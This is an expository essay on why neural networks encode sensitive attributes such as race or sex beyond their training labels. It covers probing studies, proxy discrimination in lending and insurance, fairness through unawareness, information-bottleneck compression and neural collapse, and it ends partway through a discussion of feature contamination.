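# Why Machine Learning Models Learn Sensitive Attributes They Were Not Trained to Predict

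## The argument that a model learns only what its label requires

Machine learning models often encode information about people that nobody trained them to predict. A model trained to detect disease on scans may also encode the patient's race in a form that someone else can extract. This matters for privacy, because the patient never agreed to reveal it, and for discrimination, because the model might use information that its developers thought they had withheld.

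Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a small neural network to tell men from women in photographs of faces, and it was right for about 90% of new faces. They then took the 64 numbers that the network computes from each photograph just before its output, and trained a second classifier to predict race from those numbers alone. That classifier was right for 62% of new faces, while always guessing the largest racial group would have been right for 43%. Sex and race were almost unrelated in the photo collection, so race on its own was no use for telling men from women. Song and Shmatikov call it overlearning when a model comes to recognise attributes that are not part of its training objective.

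Supervised training uses examples that each pair an input X (here a photograph) with a label Y (here man or woman), which the developer wants the model to predict. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is, and training adjusts the network's internal weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. The finished network has an encoder, which turns the input into a list of numbers called a representation Z, and a head, which turns Z into a prediction. A sensitive attribute S is a fact about a person, such as race, sex, age or health status, that law or ethics treats as needing protection. The second classifier in the face experiment is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on the representations of a frozen model to test what they contain. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which researchers have used mostly on language models.

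### The four premises

The face result is surprising because there is a respectable argument against it. The argument runs like this:

1. Training keeps features that reduce prediction error.
2. A feature unrelated to the label does not reduce prediction error.
3. What does not reduce prediction error is not kept.
4. The sensitive attribute is unrelated to the label, or the developer has deleted its column from the data.

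So the model does not learn the sensitive attribute.

Premise 1 comes close to describing what training is. The textbook chapter *Classification* defines the goal as minimising the expected loss over a population. For a yes-or-no label where both kinds of mistake count equally, the best possible rule is to answer "yes" whenever P(Y = 1 | X = x) is above one half. If the label is whether a photograph shows a woman, the rule depends only on the probability that it does, and discarding everything else about the photograph would not make the predictions worse.

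Premise 2 holds only if "unrelated" means unrelated in combination with the other features as well as alone. A coin the photographer flips before each shot meets this condition, so the result won't help anyone guess who is in the picture. But Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, point out that a variable useless by itself can be useful together with others. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women, but the blood level that signals it is higher in men. Sex alone doesn't help predict the diagnosis, but it improves a prediction based on the blood level. A developer who checks only whether S correlates with Y will miss this. Faces may be an example, since Song and Shmatikov suggest that there may be no set of features that accurately gives the gender of a face but not its race.

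The third premise, that a network will not learn a feature that does not help with its task, does not follow from the first. Training pushes out features that make predictions worse, but it does not put the same pressure on features that neither help nor hurt. Limited capacity need not exclude these features either. Shmatikov and Song, in *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, note that modern networks have enough spare capacity to memorise randomly assigned labels. They ask for training methods that capture only as much information as the task needs, which would be unnecessary if ordinary training already did so. Belinkov describes experiments where every training example has the same value of some property, so the property cannot help with the task. He notes that one would expect the model not to learn the property, yet a probe could still learn to predict it.

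Premise 4 has two versions that are easily confused. The first is that S and Y are statistically unrelated in this population. The second is that a model cannot discriminate on an attribute, such as race, that is not among its inputs. Stanford's course text *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* presents this second idea as the "folk theory" of fair machine learning. It appeals because anyone can check a list of inputs, and US law requires credit-scoring models to leave protected attributes off that list. But deleting a column does not make S unrelated to Y, and it does not remove proxies, which are remaining inputs, such as a postcode, that are statistically related to S. The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)* gives the same warning about what it describes as the most basic fairness intervention. Deletion is not even possible for a photograph, which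 has no race column.

### What "learning" an attribute can mean

The conclusion is ambiguous. If a network finds disease on chest X-rays and S is the patient's race, "the model has learned race" could mean any of four things.

Race is *recoverable* if some classifier can predict it from the X-ray better than a baseline guess, whether or not anyone has built the disease model. It is *encoded* if a probe can predict it from the disease model's representation, Z. It is *used* if changing or deleting the encoded information changes the model's diagnosis of the same scan. It is *disclosed* if someone finds it out. For example, a hospital might compute Z on its own machines and send it to a cloud company for the final step, where an employee could run a probe on it. Engineers do split systems this way, sometimes to protect privacy, because the original image never leaves the hospital.

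Any attribute a model encodes must be recoverable from the X-ray, because anyone with the image could run the encoder and then the probe. But the model does not necessarily use every attribute it encodes. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) show this in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* with a toy task about coloured shapes. A network sorts objects by colour by putting certain weights on its features. A new head that puts different weights on the same features can sort the objects perfectly by shape, even though shape plays no part in the sorting by colour. The researchers compare a positive probe result to a positive result from a diagnostic test that catches every true case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

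The gender classifier has no output for race, so it cannot predict race itself. In most studies a second classifier does this, and somebody has to train it on examples with known group labels. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) stresses how much this requires of an attacker, who must obtain such labels and match them to the right representations. The requirement is not prohibitive. In the usual attack, described in *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025), an outsider with full access to a published model runs a labelled collection through it and trains a classifier on the resulting representations. Song and Shmatikov's attacker needs only the ability to query the encoder and a labelled collection, which may come from a different source than the target's data.

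Other studies fine-tune a copy of the model, which means attaching a new head and training the whole model further on a small labelled set. This also changes the encoder, so a good result shows only that the model was a useful starting point for predicting S, not that its original representation already held S in readable form. Sometimes the output score alone reveals something about S. Glocker and colleagues found that their model's scores for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) were distributed slightly differently for Black patients, so a person who saw only the score would learn a little about race. With a chatbot, a user can ask how old the writer of a message is and get a guess, without a second classifier or access to the model's internals.

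### Generalisation and memorisation

Testing a model's accuracy cannot show whether it has learned more than its task requires, because accuracy on new data depends only on the model's predictions. Imagine two models that are identical except that the second has one extra number in its representation, a code for the person's race, which the head multiplies by zero. The two models give the same prediction for every input, so no accuracy test can distinguish them, even though the second encodes race perfectly. Shmatikov and Song make the same criticism of test accuracy in practice. When they plotted the features of a gender classifier layer by layer, the top layer grouped faces by gender, while lower layers also separated them by race.

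Attribute leakage is also easy to confuse with the memorisation of individuals. Attribute leakage is how much a representation or output reveals S to someone who examines it. In the face experiment, it affected people whose photographs were not in the network's training data, because the probe relied on patterns that hold across faces. Memorisation concerns the particular people in the training data. The standard test for it is membership inference, which *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) defines as working out whether a specific data point was in a model's training set. Membership inference succeeds most easily against overfitted models, which have learned their training examples exactly and do badly on new ones.

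So preventing overfitting need not prevent attribute leakage, and Liu, Wen and colleagues (2021) present evidence in *ML-Doctor* that it does not. They trained image classifiers of several designs and attacked each in several ways. More overfitting made membership inference easier but had no clear relationship with how well an attacker could infer attributes. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because every model had fitted its training images perfectly, and the models differed only in how much worse they did on new images. The researchers ran a better test by retraining one network with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can have much influence. The network was trained to predict race from faces, and the attacker tried to infer sex from its representation.

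| | Ordinary training | Private training, setting 1 | Private training, setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | 66.0% | 50.4% | 50.1% |
| Inferring sex from the representation | 79.2% | 78.2% | 72.4% |
| The model's own task (race) | 81.8% | 69.8% | 68.0% |

With differential privacy, membership inference fell to chance. Inference of sex hardly changed in one setting and fell by seven points in the other, and some of that fall may reflect a worse model, because the network also lost a lot of accuracy on its own task. This result should be expected, because differential privacy hides the contribution of any one person, while the visual differences between men and women are shared across many people.

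The separation is not complete. Memorisation can persist even when a model generalises well. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) quotes an earlier finding that memorisation starts early in training and that stopping sooner does not prevent it. "Attribute inference" also has two meanings. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) it refers specifically to a risk for people in the training data, and that risk does grow with overfitting. Papers that seem to disagree about whether attribute inference is linked to overfitting may therefore be measuring different things.

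### How to read a probe's score

A probe that predicts race from a model's representation with 78% accuracy may have learned nothing from that representation. In one of the two X-ray collections that Glocker and colleagues studied, 78% of the scans came from White patients, so a probe that always answered "White" would score 78%. *Probing with Noise* (2022) points out that a probe can learn the group sizes even when the representation holds no information, and recommends training the same probe on random numbers for comparison. A probe's score is meaningful only after subtracting the baseline, which is the accuracy one can reach without the model's representation.

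Many medical studies avoid the problem of group sizes by reporting the area under the curve (AUC). For race, this is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score for that group than it gives a randomly chosen non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, whatever the group's size.

A probe that does better than guessing does not show where the information came from. Glocker and colleagues used the same kind of probe to predict race from three networks. On a network trained to detect disease, the probe had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.80, depending on the racial group. On a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs without medical images, the AUCs were 0.77 to 0.79. On an untrained network with random weights, they were 0.67 to 0.75, which is more than half of the trained networks' improvement over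 guessing. A random network scrambles the information in its input without destroying it, so a probe can recover some of it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) reports the same for handwritten digits, where the first layers of an untrained network already gave useful features.

The argument about labels needs both comparisons because "the model does not learn race" can mean two things. If it means that race is absent from the representation, then predicting race from the representation better than by guessing refutes it, and this is the comparison that matters to a patient worried about disclosure. If it means that training on the label did not make race easier to read, the right comparison is with an untrained network. Race was easier to read from the disease model than from the untrained network, but no easier than from a model trained on everyday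 photographs. The improvement therefore probably came from general-purpose image features rather than anything particular to disease labels.

The second comparison can eliminate a result entirely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a test on BERT, a widely used language model. The test used probes to predict from each layer whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing. The test then applied the same probes to 100 copies of the network with randomised weights and computed a p-value of (1 + k)/101, where k is the number of copies that did at least as well as the trained model. No layer's result was statistically significant. The same may not hold for race in images, since sentiment is not a sensitive attribute and individual words reveal much of it. But a study that reports only how much probes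 beat guessing has not shown that training put the information in the model.

A probe's size can also make its results misleading. A large probe may memorise its training examples instead of reading Z. Belinkov describes a check for this, in which researchers shuffle the labels at random and see how well the probe still does. A probe that is too simple may fail even when the attribute is in the representation in a form that a stronger classifier could read.

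## How a deleted attribute is rebuilt from the remaining inputs

Suppose an insurer deletes the sex column from its records and trains a model to predict claims from the remaining columns. According to the fourth premise of the argument, deleting the column is enough to stop the model from learning sex. This premise can be tested statistically, without an experiment, because the records determine the best possible prediction from the remaining columns, whatever kind of model the insurer trains.

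Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, write this best prediction as a weighted average. For an attribute with two values, 0 and 1, it is

E[Y | X = x] = P(S = 0 | X = x) × E[Y | X = x, S = 0] + P(S = 1 | X = x) × E[Y | X = x, S = 1].

The left side is the average claim among people whose remaining columns are x, and no other prediction from x has a smaller average squared error. The right side is a weighted average of the two predictions that a model with the sex column would make for such a person, one for each sex. The weights are the probabilities that a person with columns x is a man or a woman. Nobody has to program these weights, because they follow from the mix of records in the data. If 90% of the records with columns x belong to men, 90% of the claims being averaged are men's.

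Writing p(x) for P(S = 1 | X = x), the same formula becomes

E[Y | X = x] = E[Y | X = x, S = 0] + p(x) × (E[Y | X = x, S = 1] − E[Y | X = x, S = 0]).

The last term affects the prediction only if two conditions hold. First, S must be recoverable from X, so that p(x) differs between people. Second, S must help predict Y among people who are otherwise alike, so that the difference in brackets is not zero. When both hold, the best prediction includes a guess at S (unless the terms happen to cancel), and a model without that guess makes larger errors. Premise 1 then counts against the argument's conclusion, because training keeps what reduces error.

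### Many weak proxies

Some inputs reveal S by themselves, as a first name usually reveals sex. Others reveal it only in combination, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives browsing history as an example.

Suppose that people belong to two groups of equal size, and that a model has 25 yes/no inputs, such as whether the person visited a particular website. Each input matches the person's group 60% of the time, and within each group the inputs err independently of one another. A guess based on one input is right 60% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin. A majority vote of all 25 is right whenever at least 13 of them match, and the probability of that is

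Σ (k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25 − k) ≈ 0.85,

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of 25. On average 15 inputs match, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the vote fails only when the number of matches falls more than one standard deviation short. With 101 inputs the average is about 61 matches, the standard deviation is about 5, and the vote needs 51. It is right about 98% of the time.

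A developer who inspects the inputs one at a time will not notice this. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, reports that lenders usually screen for proxies using a reviewer's judgement and each input's correlation with a protected group. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, proposes a test that flags an input if some range of its values multiplies the odds of belonging to a group by at least a set factor, such as 19. Each website in the example multiplies the odds by only 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so all 25 would pass. But the factors for independent inputs multiply. If 17 websites point to one group and 8 to the other, eight from each side cancel, and the remaining nine give odds of 1.5^9, or about 38 to 1. Sharma designed the test for single inputs and treats sets of inputs that jointly reveal S as a separate problem.

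Correlation can also miss a strong single proxy. Sharma simulated a feature for which group membership is much more common within one range of values. The group made up 20% of the population and 91% of the people in the most revealing range, yet the correlation between the feature and group membership was 0.02. Correlation summarises the relationship across the whole population, so it can be low even when a flexible model can infer membership from one range.

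The majority-vote calculation assumes that each input adds independent information, but real inputs often overlap. Postcode, commuting distance and house price all partly reflect where a person lives. If the 25 inputs were five inputs recorded five times each, the vote would be right only 68% of the time. Overlap can also limit accuracy no matter how many inputs are added. Suppose the inputs are related to S only through the kind of neighbourhood a person lives in, and the neighbourhood matches the group for 70% of people. Then 25 inputs that each match the group 60% of the time reach about 70% together, and a thousand would do no better, because even knowing the neighbourhood for certain would give the right group only 70% of the time.

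Real proxies can be weak even in combination. *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari, 2026) reports an AUC of at most 0.65 for predicting gender from the other columns in 30,000 Taiwanese credit records.

### What a proxy does to the scores

Now suppose that 30% of one group and 10% of the other default on a loan, and that nothing else in the data helps predict default. A model with no proxy for group gives everyone a score of 20%.

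A model with the 25-website vote can predict defaults better. Among the people whom the vote assigns to the high-default group, 85% belong there and 15% do not, so their default rate is 0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 10% = 27%. Among everyone else, it is 0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 10% = 13%. The model has no column for the group, but its scores for these two sets of people now differ by 14 percentage points, compared with 20 points between the groups' true rates.

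| How often the proxy reads the group correctly | Score if it points to the 30% group | Score if it points to the 10% group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 20% | 20% |
| 60% (one website) | 22% | 18% |
| 85% (vote of 25) | 27% | 13% |
| 98% (vote of 101) | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| 100% (as good as the column) | 30% | 10% |

The 85% proxy reduces squared error by about half as much as the deleted column would have. Unlike the column, it also misclassifies about 15% of the people in the low-default group, who get a score of 27% because their browsing resembles that of the other group.

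### Fairness through unawareness

Leaving S out of the inputs to try to make a model fair is called fairness through unawareness. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call it "fairness through blindness" and list redundant encoding as one way to discriminate despite it. A redundant encoding is a copy of the attribute, in another form, among the remaining inputs. In their example, deleting the fields for a man's sex and for whom he is interested in from his Facebook profile would almost surely not hide that he is gay, because his male friends' stated preferences help predict his own. With months or years of online activity, they write, group membership may be "embedded holographically" in the history, so no short list of deletions would remove it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, also reject unawareness as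 ineffective because of redundant encodings.

A developer might then delete the obvious proxies too. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that this does little when S predicts the outcome in a way that no permitted input captures more directly, because the model will use less obvious proxies. In the website example, a developer could delete 76 of the 101 websites, and a vote of the other 25 would still be right 85% of the time.

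Deleting the group column is unreliable, but it can still reduce the gap in decisions between groups. Suppose a lender rejects everyone with a score above 20%. With the group column, it would reject everyone in the high-default group and nobody in the other. With the 85% proxy instead, it would reject 85% of the high-default group and 15% of the other, and with a single website, 60% and 40%. *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (Höltgen and Oliver, 2025) shows more generally that a cut-off can turn a difference in outcome rates into a larger difference in decisions, and that leaving S out can reduce this gap. Across several datasets, Höltgen and Oliver found models without S that were fairer than models with it and almost as accurate. In a real case about assigning unemployed people to job training, the model without S performed equally well.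 They do not claim that leaving S out guarantees fairness, and the benefit depends on how weak the remaining proxies are.

### When the best prediction ignores the attribute

The defender of premise 4 is right about one important kind of case, where S adds no information about Y beyond what the other inputs provide. The difference in brackets is then zero, so the guess p(x) drops out of the formula, however accurate it is.

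Lindholm and colleagues construct such a case, in which an insurer has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, that are unrelated to each other and correlate with S at 0.1 and 0.9. Together they account for 82% of the variation in S (0.1² + 0.9²), so S can largely be recovered from them. But a customer's expected claim is X₁, whatever the values of X₂ and S. The best price is therefore X₁, which doesn't depend on X₂, the input more strongly correlated with S.

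That price still has a correlation of 0.1 with S, because X₁ does. A correlation between a model's scores and S therefore does not by itself show that the scores rely on a guess at S. Prince and Schwarcz make the same distinction with an imaginary life insurer. Its model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to genetic testing for BRCA variants, which are linked to certain cancers. Group membership predicts claims because members are more likely to have a family history of these cancers. Membership would probably stop being predictive if the insurer added genetic risk to the model, but would probably remain as predictive as before if it added race instead. Membership is therefore a proxy for genetic risk and probably not for race, even though the pricing burdens Black customers more.

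The defender's condition is easy to misapply because a perfect proxy also satisfies it. Suppose the loan applicants' browsing always revealed their group. Adding the group column back would not improve the model, yet the scores would be 30% and 10%, as if the lender had used the column. A developer who restores S and sees no gain in accuracy may therefore be wrong to conclude that the model was not relying on S. The defence needs the stronger condition that S adds nothing beyond the inputs that bear on Y in their own right.

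A pricing formula by Lindholm and colleagues can separate the two cases by replacing the guess p(x) with the same fixed weight for every customer. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) restates the formula and notes that it gives the same price as simple deletion when Y is independent of S given X. In the loan example with the 85% proxy and equal weights, the formula would give everyone 20%. The lender could not apply it with a perfect proxy, because the data would contain nobody who belonged to one group but browsed like the other.

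### Models that must accept both groups at the same rate

Some developers want equal outcomes across groups but leave S out of the deployed model's inputs. They use S only during training, to compare the groups' acceptance rates. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines what such models do. In the extreme case, a function g recovers S exactly from the remaining inputs X. A developer can then replace any rule f(X, S) with f(X, g(X)), which makes the same decisions without formally using S.

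X usually reveals S only in part. Lipton and colleagues simulated this case with hiring records for 2,000 people. Men had about 11 years of work experience on average and women about 5, and women tended to have longer hair. Past employers had hired on experience alone. An ordinary model decided on experience and ignored hair, as a defender of premise 4 would predict, and it hired men at a higher rate. The researchers then trained a model that was required to hire men and women at equal rates, and it came close by favouring people with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with 12 or more years of experience, whom past employers would have hired, and accepted several long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

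The same thing happened with about 9,000 real applications to a US master's programme in computer science, although the researchers added the bias themselves by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. The other columns predicted gender only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59. When the researchers required more equal admission rates, which was supposed to help women, 43 applicants in the test half went from admission to rejection. Only five of them were women, and their other details resembled those of male applicants.

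Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that this is not specific to one algorithm. If predictions must have the same distribution in two groups, the most accurate rule that cannot take S as an input depends on both the ordinary best prediction of Y and an estimate of which group the person belongs to. A guess at S is therefore useful even where S adds nothing about Y. Lipton and colleagues point out that developers would have an incentive to add inputs that predict S but have no bearing on the outcome. Ordinary training does not create this incentive because it has no such requirement, and the hiring model trained that way ignored hair.

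### The same price from two representations

The results so far concern a model's output and show less about its representation. In the insurance example, a network can compute the best price from a representation that contains only X₁, or from one that also contains X₂, which the head ignores. The predictions and the loss are the same either way, as with the unused code for race in the earlier example. The defender's condition guarantees that the ideal price does not rely on S, but the network may still encode S. A probe could account for 1% of the variation in S from the first representation and 82% from the second.

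## What theory says about information the label does not need

Premise 3 implies that training will converge on the representation without S in the insurance example. Information theory lets us state that claim precisely enough to check it.

The mutual information of A and B, written I(A; B), is the average amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The vote of 25 websites, which identifies a person's group 85% of the time, carries 0.39 bits about the group, and a single website that is right 60% of the time carries 0.03. Mutual information is zero if and only if A and B are independent, so it is positive even for a relationship confined to one range of values, for which correlation can be zero.

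Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, use mutual information to define two properties of a representation Z. It is sufficient if it keeps everything the input reveals about the label, so that I(Z; Y) = I(X; Y). It is minimal if no other sufficient representation has a smaller I(Z; X), which means that it keeps as little else about the input as possible. They call anything that affects the input but is independent of the label a nuisance. Race was close to being a nuisance in Song and Shmatikov's face experiment. For a sufficient Z and any nuisance N, Achille and Soatto prove that

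I(Z; N) ≤ I(Z; X) − I(X; Y).

The right side is the surplus, which is how much more information Z holds about the input than the label requires. Suppose each input consists of two independent coin tosses, the label Y and the sensitive attribute S. A representation that copies only Y holds the one bit the label requires and reveals nothing about S. A representation that copies both tosses has a surplus of one bit, all of it about S. In richer data, the surplus may have nothing to do with S. For example, a face classifier could hold a hundred surplus bits about the wallpaper behind people.

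In these terms, the argument that a model learns only what its label requires is a claim that training produces minimal representations.

### What the loss leaves undecided

Developers usually train classifiers with the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the true label a low probability. The lowest average loss that any head can reach from Z is H(Y | Z), the uncertainty about Y that remains after seeing Z. Appending S, or the best guess at S that the input allows, to a sufficient Z gives a longer representation Z⁺. Extra information cannot increase the remaining uncertainty, so H(Y | Z⁺) ≤ H(Y | Z). Z⁺ comes from the input X and cannot predict Y better than X does, so H(Y | Z⁺) ≥ H(Y | X). Because Z is sufficient, H(Y | Z) = H(Y | X). All three quantities are therefore equal, and adding S does not change the lowest attainable loss.

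S brings no benefit here, but it carries no cost either. Achille and Soatto discuss an objective that does include a cost, the information bottleneck:

H(Y | Z) + β × I(Z; X).

This objective is the ordinary cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on all the information Z holds about the input. In the coin example with β = 0.01, copying only Y gives a loss of 0.01 and copying both tosses gives 0.02, so minimizing the loss favors the smaller representation. Ordinary training omits the penalty, so both give a loss of zero.

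Even a minimal representation protects S only if S is independent of Y. Suppose the lender in the earlier example has only the 85% vote as its input. Its two scores, 27% and 13%, are a minimal representation, and anyone who sees a score can guess the applicant's group with 85% accuracy. A network can also need S to make its prediction but not need to keep it. In the disease example, the network could subtract the normal blood level for the patient's sex and pass on only the difference. That difference may reveal nothing about sex, even though the network needed the patient's sex to calculate it.

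A network computes each layer from the one before, so no layer can hold more information about S than the previous one. This follows from the data processing inequality, which gives I(X; S) ≥ I(Z₁; S) ≥ I(Z₂; S), and so on through the layers. Layers do not have to lose information, though. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory and its Applications* (2021) notes that some network designs guarantee that every step is reversible, so they lose none.

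Achille and Soatto show that a narrow or noisy layer forces a model to lose some information the label does not need, because the information the label does need takes up part of the layer's limited capacity. But capacity is rarely that limited. At the usual 32 bits per number, the 64 numbers in the face classifier's representation can hold 2,048 bits. The man-or-woman label takes up one bit, and a race label with five values would need at most 2.3 more.

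### Whether training discards the surplus anyway

Even if the loss does not determine whether a network keeps information the label does not need, the training procedure may. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported evidence that it does. They trained small networks to give a yes-or-no label to patterns of 12 binary inputs. Each pattern carried 12 bits of information, but the label depended only on which of 64 sets the pattern belonged to, so 6 bits were enough to predict it as well as possible.

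Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated how much information each layer held about the input and about the label during training. Both amounts rose at first. Then, over a much longer phase, information about the input fell, although the loss had no penalty for holding it. They attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which bases each adjustment of the weights on a small random sample of examples. Once the error is small, the adjustments are mostly noise, and they argued that this noise removes details of the input that the label does not depend on. If networks generally compressed their inputs in this way, premise 3 would have the mechanism it lacks.

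Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and saw the same compression. They then changed the activation function, the operation each neuron applies to its weighted sum of inputs. The original networks used tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Saxe and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, which is more common in practice and leaves positive numbers unchanged but turns negative ones into zero. With ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training, with no compression phase.

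Saxe and colleagues traced the difference to how information is measured. A network's outputs are exact functions of its input, so the information they hold about a continuous input is generally infinite. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had obtained a finite figure by sorting each neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Saxe and colleagues calculated the effect of this binning on a single tanh neuron. While the neuron's weight is small, its outputs are near zero and occupy few bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread over more bins and the measured information rises. When the weight is very large, nearly all outputs fall in the two end bins, and the measured information drops to about one bit. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they do not collect in two end bins this way.

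A probe receives the actual numbers, so it can distinguish outputs of 0.9991 and 0.9994 even though they fall in the same bin. A drop in binned information is therefore weak evidence that S has become harder to read.

Randomness in training did not explain the compression either. Tanh networks compressed about as much as before when Saxe and colleagues computed each adjustment to the weights from the whole training set, which removes the randomness.

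Later studies did not produce a simple rule for when networks compress. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that ReLU networks sometimes compress and sometimes do not, depending on their random starting weights. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) calls the results for supervised networks inconsistent.

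Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights, does seem to matter. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes an experiment on handwritten digits in which ReLU networks compressed with weight decay but not without it. In the earlier example of an unused code for race, weight decay would shrink the encoder weights that produce that number at every step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.0005, each step multiplies them by 0.99995, and after 100,000 steps they are below 1% of their original size. A probe can still multiply the number back up, unless it has become so small that rounding or noise destroys it. Weight decay also has less effect on S when the weights that carry S are useful for the label too.

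The whole dispute concerns I(Z; X), the total information the representation holds about the input. That total is a poor measure of I(Z; S), the information the representation holds about the sensitive attribute. A yes-or-no attribute accounts for at most one bit, so a network could discard thousands of other bits and keep that one, or lose it even as the total rises.

Saxe and colleagues observed something like the second case. They gave a linear network, which has no activation function, 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the label and 70 were noise. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs grew at first and then fell, while total information about the input kept rising. This supports premise 3 more directly than the compression phase does, because it concerns the irrelevant part of the input. But the case was favourable because the irrelevant inputs were separate from the relevant ones,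 whereas sex and race affect the same pixels of a face. The researchers also had to calculate as if the layer contained random noise to get finite figures, so information counted as lost when a weight merely became small.

### Neural collapse

Neural collapse, another late-stage effect, could remove S more thoroughly. In neural collapse, the representations of all training examples with the same label converge to a single point, their class average. The full definition also requires the class averages to spread out symmetrically and the head's weights to line up with them (Sakamoto and Sato, 2025, *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*). In a fully collapsed gender classifier, every training photograph of a woman would have the same 64 numbers. A probe could learn from those numbers that the person is a woman, but it could predict her race only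 as far as race is related to gender.

Most proofs that collapse is optimal treat the representations as free variables, as if training could move each example's representation directly, without an encoder. A common version also penalises large-norm representations. If the head is held fixed and every point in a class is replaced with the class average, the average loss cannot rise, because cross-entropy is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the representation. The penalty falls unless the points were already identical, so at the optimum each class occupies a single point.

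This reasoning does not depend on the photographs and would hold even if the labels were assigned at random. A real encoder uses the same weights for every face, and the proof gives no reason to think that those weights can map two very different-looking women to the same point. It also does not cover photographs outside the training set. Sakamoto and Sato likewise object that the free-variable setting cannot reflect the properties of the input data. Experiments can partly answer whether differences within a class survive, for example by training on coarse labels that merge several finer classes.

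Sakamoto and Sato instead analyse networks whose weights change during training, and they connect collapse to the compression dispute. They scale the representations so that the longest has length 1, and let V be the average squared distance between a representation and its class average. To keep information finite, they add random noise of size σ to each number. They then prove that

I(Z; X | Y) ≤ V / (2σ²).

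The left side is the information Z carries about the input beyond what the label reveals. S can affect Z only through the input, so the same bound limits how much Z reveals about S among people with the same label, and that amount approaches zero as V does.

The protection this gives depends on the noise. The bound is in natural-logarithm units, in which a yes-or-no attribute carries at most 0.69. With σ = 0.1, the bound rules out full disclosure of such an attribute only if V is below about 0.014. With σ = 0.01, V must be below 0.00014. A hospital that sends exact representations to a cloud company adds no noise, so the bound sets no limit. Differences within a class may be tiny compared with differences between classes and still be large enough for a probe to use.

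Collapse can also be slow. Sakamoto and Sato prove that, in their setting, the training loss becomes small after a number of steps proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while collapse takes a number proportional to 1/(λη), where λ is the strength of weight decay. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, collapse at λ = 0.001 takes a thousand times as many steps as fitting the labels. A developer who stops training when accuracy stops improving might therefore stop before collapse happens. The proof assumes a squared-error loss, weight decay, and a particular network shape and starting weights.

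In their experiments on handwritten digits, stronger weight decay made both V and the estimated surplus fall sooner, as the theory predicts. The surplus estimates are rough, since some were negative and true mutual information cannot be, but a second measure of dependence showed the same pattern. In one network, which started from unusually large weights, the training digits had converged to single points after 100,000 steps. New digits had also moved closer to others of their class, but the network still misclassified 12% of them. Sakamoto and Sato prove that the gap in V between training examples and new ones shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples per class. Collapse therefore protects patients whose scans were not in the training data less than it protects the training patients, especially when the training set is small.

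### How training can add an unrelated feature

The results so far allow a network to keep S but do not explain why it would learn S. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves that training can increase a network's weights on features unrelated to the label. The paper aims to explain why networks fail when conditions change and does not discuss privacy, but its setting is close to the one in premise 3.

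Each example in their model has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and an input

x = y × (c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + …) + (b₁n₁ + b₂n₂ + …).

The m's and n's are fixed directions in the input, all at right angles to one another. The c's are the strengths of the core features, the b's are the strengths of the background features, and all of them vary randomly and independently between 0 and 1. The label flips the sign of the core features and has no effect on the background. Suppose one of the b's is a sensitive attribute, such as how light a person's skin appears in a photograph. The core features determine the label perfectly, so this attribute does not help predict it, either alone or in combination with other features.

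The network has one layer of ReLU neurons, whose outputs are summed with fixed weights so that some neurons count towards +1 and the others towards −1. A neuron is active when its weighted sum of inputs is positive. Only examples that activate a neuron change its weights, because an inactive neuron outputs zero and would still output zero if its weights changed slightly.

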